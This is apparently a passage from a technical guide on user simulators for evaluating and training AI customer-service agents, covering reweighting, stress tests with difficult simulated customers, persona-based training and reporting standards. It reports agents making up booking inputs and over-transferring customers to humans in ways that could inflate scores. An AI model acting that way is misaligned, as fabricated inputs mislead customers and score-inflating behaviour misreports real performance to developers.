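Nobody has established how many conversations the last option takes. The survey models needed about 3,000 answers, each a single choice from a short list, while UserLM-8b was trained on 343,951 conversations. A developer can train on a quarter, half and then all of the data, measuring the gap from real users each time. If the gap is still shrinking at the last step, more conversations will probably help. If it has stopped shrinking and a prompted model is still closer to real users, collecting more of the same data is unlikely to be worthwhile.

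## Using a varied population in tests and training

Suppose a shop's agent succeeds with 80% of cooperative customers, 60% of terse ones and 30% of hostile ones. A collapsed simulator that plays only cooperative customers gives a success rate of 80%. A population with equal numbers of each type gives about 57%. If the shop's real customers are 60% cooperative, 30% terse and 10% hostile, the developer should expect a success rate after launch of

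0.6 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.1 × 30% = 69%

This calculation, called reweighting, multiplies the success rate for each type by that type's share of real customers.

### Which average to report

The 69% figure is the right one for forecasting how the agent will perform after launch. The 57% figure is useful for checking whether a new version of the agent copes better with the whole range of customers, especially when nobody knows the real shares. The 80% figure describes only how the agent does with cooperative customers, and a developer who reports it should say so.

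An average success rate can hide a serious weakness, so it should come with the rates for each user type. The table compares the shop's agent (A) with an invented competitor (B).

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative customers | 80% | 90% |
| Terse customers | 60% | 60% |
| Hostile customers | 30% | 0% |
| Average with equal numbers | 57% | 50% |
| Average with real shares | 69% | 72% |

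Agent B has the higher expected success rate but fails every hostile customer. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much those failures harm the shop, which the expected success rate does not measure.

If the developer knows the real shares only roughly, a range reflects that uncertainty better than a single figure. For example, if between 5% and 20% of customers are hostile, and the rest are cooperative or terse in the same proportions as before, Agent A's expected success rate is between 65% and 71%.

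Simulating equal numbers of each type makes the overall average only slightly less precise. With 100 conversations of each type, the standard error of Agent A's reweighted average is 2.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if the 300 conversations follow the real shares. But equal numbers reduce the standard error for hostile customers alone from 8.4 points, with the 30 conversations that the real shares would provide, to 4.6 points with 100.

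### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting can't correct for a type of customer that the simulator never plays, because the tests produce no success rate for that type. Suppose another 10% of the shop's customers leave after the first refusal, and the simulator plays none of them. If the agent succeeds with 69% of everyone else, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 62% to 72%, depending on how often it succeeds with the missing customers. A developer who doesn't know how common these customers are can't calculate even this range.

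The same problem arises when a persona changes the prompt but not the simulator's behaviour. If the simulator receives a "hostile" persona but plays its usual courteous customer, the agent will succeed with about 80% of the supposedly hostile customers, and the reweighted average will be too high. The developer therefore has to check that each persona changes the simulator's behaviour before weighting results by persona.

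Sorting customers by how they behaved in the transcript creates a different problem, because the agent affects their behaviour. If patient customers turn hostile after the agent's third mistake, the hostile group's low success rate partly reflects the agent's errors. It is safer to define types by how customers react to a particular event, and to count only the customers who experienced it.

### Why more runs don't repair a narrow population

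Running more conversations reduces random error but leaves the bias from a narrow population unchanged. In the shop example, 100 conversations with the collapsed simulator give a 95% interval of about 72% to 88%, and 10,000 conversations narrow it to between 79.2% and 80.8%. Both intervals exclude the real success rate of 69%.

Even the random error may fall less than expected if the extra runs repeat the same few personas. When n conversations use k runs per persona, they are worth about as much for estimating the population average as

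n / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

conversations that each use a different persona. The ICC is the share of variation that comes from the persona. With ten personas, 100 runs each and an ICC of 0.3, the 1,000 conversations are worth only about 33. The developer would learn more from adding personas than from repeating those ten.

Running a test with several simulators can show whether a result depends on one model or prompt. But as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* points out, agreement among simulators can't replace a check with people, since the simulators may all be missing the same human behaviour.

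### Stress tests with difficult customers

Two studies made simulated customers harder to deal with while keeping their tasks the same. In *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (2026), He, Kumar and colleagues changed the simulator's internal activations instead of its prompt. Their method finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait, such as impatience or incoherence, and pushes the model along it as it writes. A developer can make the trait stronger or weaker and combine it with others. This lowered average performance on τ-bench by 2% to 30%, depending on the agent. The training test in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* used four of these customers: sceptical, incoherent, impatient and confused.

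Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, simulated four kinds of behaviour drawn from marketing research and real chats:

- Some customers ask for services that the agent can't provide, such as a window seat when the booking system has no seat selection.
- Some digress into unrelated topics and complain if the agent ignores them.
- Some grow impatient when the agent reports a failure or takes too long. They become more likely to lose their temper each time, and stay cynical once they have.
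- Some send very short messages or press send halfway through a sentence.

The researchers tested five agents on 157 τ-bench tasks and 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations about travel and restaurants. The table shows success rates averaged over the agents.

| Simulated customer | MultiWOZ | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 61.0% | 29.7% |
| Asks for unavailable services | 54.1% | 26.7% |
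| Digresses | 46.6% | 22.7% |
| Impatient | 55.1% | 26.8% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 49.5% | 27.8% |

Digression reduced agents' success the most. Shim and colleagues report an average drop of 29.1% relative to each agent's success with cooperative customers. The average absolute drop is about 11 percentage points.

Agents also differed widely, which the averages don't show. No single behaviour lowered the MultiWOZ score of GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest agent, by more than five points from 92.7%. But its success rate dropped to 76.1% when customers both digressed and sent incomplete messages. Testing one behaviour at a time can therefore miss a weakness that appears only when behaviours are combined.

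The transcripts show why agents failed. Agents skipped the booking more often when customers digressed. Impatient customers made every agent apologise more, which used up some of its 30 steps per task. When customers sent incomplete messages, agents on MultiWOZ more often made up inputs for the booking system.

Difficult customers can also raise an agent's score for the wrong reason. Agents transferred these customers to a human far too often, which could count as a success on tasks where a transfer is the correct outcome. The researchers therefore excluded eight such τ-bench tasks.

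### Whether difficult customers resemble real ones

A fall in success shows that an agent has a weakness, but not how often real customers would expose it. Shim and colleagues made sure their simulated customers at least pursued the original goal. A program tracked which details the customer had given, another model prevented the customer from ending the conversation too soon, and the researchers reran any conversation in which the customer left out essential information. The drops in success are therefore good evidence that the customers' manner caused the failures.

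The same safeguards make the customers less realistic, because an impatient one can insult the agent but can't leave the conversation. Real impatient customers might cause more failures than simulated ones do. But few people may expect a booking agent to discuss their hobbies and complain when it doesn't, so digressing customers might cause fewer failures in practice than in the test.

Nine annotators compared these customers with ones given the same traits only through a prompt. They preferred the new version for all four behaviours, and their preference ranged from two to one for digression to unanimous for incomplete messages. But they didn't compare either version with real customers. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra and colleagues make a related criticism of both stress tests, noting that researchers usually specify such traits by hand instead of deriving them from how people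 behave.

Real impatience may also depend on what the assistant does. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant with simulated users whose impatience followed a simple rule. Human participants answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions, which the rule did not account for. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough, and continue while something important is still missing. A simulated customer with a fixed limit of three questions would behave the same whether or not the questions were useful.

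Making every simulated customer more difficult wouldn't correct a default simulator's errors either. *Lost in Simulation* found that tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones. Chance explains part of the underestimate, because the researchers chose the hardest tasks for the agent's low success rate in simulation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, the prompt that moved some of GPT-5 mini's behaviours closer to people's also made the simulated success rates less accurate. Their gap from the success rates with human users, averaged across levels of task difficulty, grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

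Developers therefore need evidence that the agent does about as badly with real difficult customers before they include results from simulated ones in a forecast.

### Training an assistant with varied users

Training on difficult customers can reduce the failures found in stress tests. Shim and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on successful MultiWOZ conversations. When trained only on conversations with cooperative customers, the model succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative customers but only 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. When training included equal amounts of the four difficult behaviours, these rates rose to 93.5% and 85.7%, and the average over all five customer types rose from 78.8% to 86.9%.

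The model was still weakest with incomplete messages, at 78.4%. Giving them a larger share of the training data raised this to 82.3%, but scores for the other types fell slightly, so the average barely changed. Equal shares are therefore a reasonable starting point, with more data for any type on which the model has to meet a minimum standard. But the same simulator produced the training and test customers, so the experiment doesn't show that the gains would carry over to people.

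*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, published in May 2026, tested this more directly. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant with reinforcement learning, changing only the user simulator. The first simulator was a prompted chat model. The second took its opening message from a real conversation, and the third also received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or one who makes typos. The fourth was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, again with real opening messages.

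The table shows how the assistants did on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks taken from other WildChat conversations. Each task has a checklist for judging the reply. The last two columns give scores out of 100 from language-model judges. "New simulator" is another model, fine-tuned on later conversations, that was not used to train the assistants.

| Simulator used in training | Checklist items met | Wins against the original assistant | Score with its own simulator | Score with the new simulator |
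|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | – | – | 61.1 |
| Plain | 53.6% | 55.4% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% | 86.8 | 74.7 |
| Real opening message and persona | 57.7% | 61.3% | 83.8 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the plain simulator scored 88.5 with that simulator but only 73.0 with the new one. The original assistant's score also fell, from 68.5 to 61.1, so part of the drop occurs because the new simulator is a harder test. The rest suggests that training had adapted the assistant to the habits of one simulated user. The assistant trained with fine-tuned users did equally well with both simulators.

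Personas added little. The assistant trained with them beat the one trained with only real opening messages in 51.0% of direct comparisons, which could be chance. The researchers had built the small persona pool around the behaviours identified by Shim and colleagues, so a wider pool might have helped more. Using a larger model for the persona simulator made no clear difference, but a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant.

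The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. People preferred the assistant trained with fine-tuned users to the original in 58.1% of comparisons, and to the one trained with the plain simulator in 57.3%. Training with the plain simulator had no detectable benefit, as people preferred that assistant to the original in only 50.6% of comparisons. The study didn't include the assistant trained with personas, so we don't know whether people would notice the effect of personas.

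These results support training with simulated users fine-tuned on real behaviour, but they don't isolate the effect of diversity. The fine-tuned users probably wrote more realistically as well as more variably, and the researchers didn't measure how varied either population was. WildBench and the fine-tuning data also come from the same website. The live chats in the Persona Policies study gave a similar result, although the difference in success could be chance.

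A fine-tuned simulator can become less realistic while an assistant is being trained with it, because the assistant's replies gradually move away from those in the data the simulator was fine-tuned on. One suggested remedy is to start partway through real conversations and simulate only a few turns. But the assistant may then not learn to do things that only help later in the conversation, such as asking a question early on.

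### Why users in one training group must share a persona

The study used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, in which the assistant has several conversations from the same starting point. Training makes the assistant's replies more likely if their conversation scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below. If users in the group have different personas, the comparison partly measures which user was easier to please.

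Suppose an assistant has four conversations about the same request. It scores 4 and 6 with an impatient user, and 7 and 9 with a patient user. The table shows how far each score is from its group's average when all four scores form one group, and when each persona has its own group.

| User | Score | Difference in a mixed group (average 6.5) | Difference in separate groups (averages 5 and 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
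| Impatient | 4 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Impatient | 6 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Patient | 7 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Patient | 9 | +2.5 | +1 |

In the mixed group, training discourages the better way of handling the impatient user and encourages the worse way of handling the patient one. Because the personas are random, these errors would largely average out over many groups, but they make learning slower and less stable. The researchers therefore gave every user in a group the same persona and varied the persona between groups.

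Even with separate groups, the assistant learns nothing from a user it can never satisfy. If the reward is only pass or fail and every conversation with a hostile user fails, every score equals the average and training has no better conversation to reinforce. Difficult personas are most useful when the assistant succeeds with them some of the time.

### What a benchmark report should state

A reader needs to know which users produced a score before deciding what it means. A tool such as *AgentWorld* (2026) lets developers fill a population with impatient users for a stress test, and the resulting average would be misleading without that information. A report should include:

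- the simulator's model and version, its full prompt, its temperature, and the rules for ending a conversation
- where the personas or behaviours came from, how many there are, and how many times each one ran
- success rates by type of user, with the number of conversations and the margin of error for each
- the weights behind any average, and the data they came from
- how many conversations the developer discarded, and why
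- how widely behaviour varied, compared with reruns without a persona
- how simulated users differed from real ones in behaviour, task outcomes and ratings, with separate figures for each, and who the real ones were.

*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), a benchmark in which assistants help users in interactive worlds, is a good example of how to compare simulated users with real ones. It lists their behaviour side by side and shows that simulated users wrote messages of similar length to people's but sent them much more often, while people mostly worked in silence. It also checks personas by comparing differences between groups. For example, it compares the difference between novice and expert simulated users with the change between people's first and last attempts.

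### When to check with real people

Simulated users are enough to find many faults. If an agent refunds the wrong order, the developer can fix the error whether or not a real customer would have written the message that caused it. Simulated users are also suitable for rerunning old tests after a developer changes the agent.

Developers need to test an agent with real people before claiming that it will succeed with a certain share of customers, or that users will prefer it to another agent. This is particularly important after training against a simulator, because the agent may have learned behaviour that works only with that simulator. Developers should also repeat the test when the agent will serve a new group of users, because simulators represent some groups less accurately than others.

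Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard ones. The report should state whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stayed the same with people.

A small human study can detect only large errors. With 100 conversations, a success rate of 69% has a margin of error of about nine points. Reliably distinguishing agents with success rates of 69% and 84% takes about 120 conversations per agent, and distinguishing 69% from 74% takes about 1,300. If two agents are that close in simulation, a small study can't show which is better, but it can show whether both do much worse with people than with simulated users. Participants should be free to abandon a task without losing their pay, or the study will miss the customers who give up.
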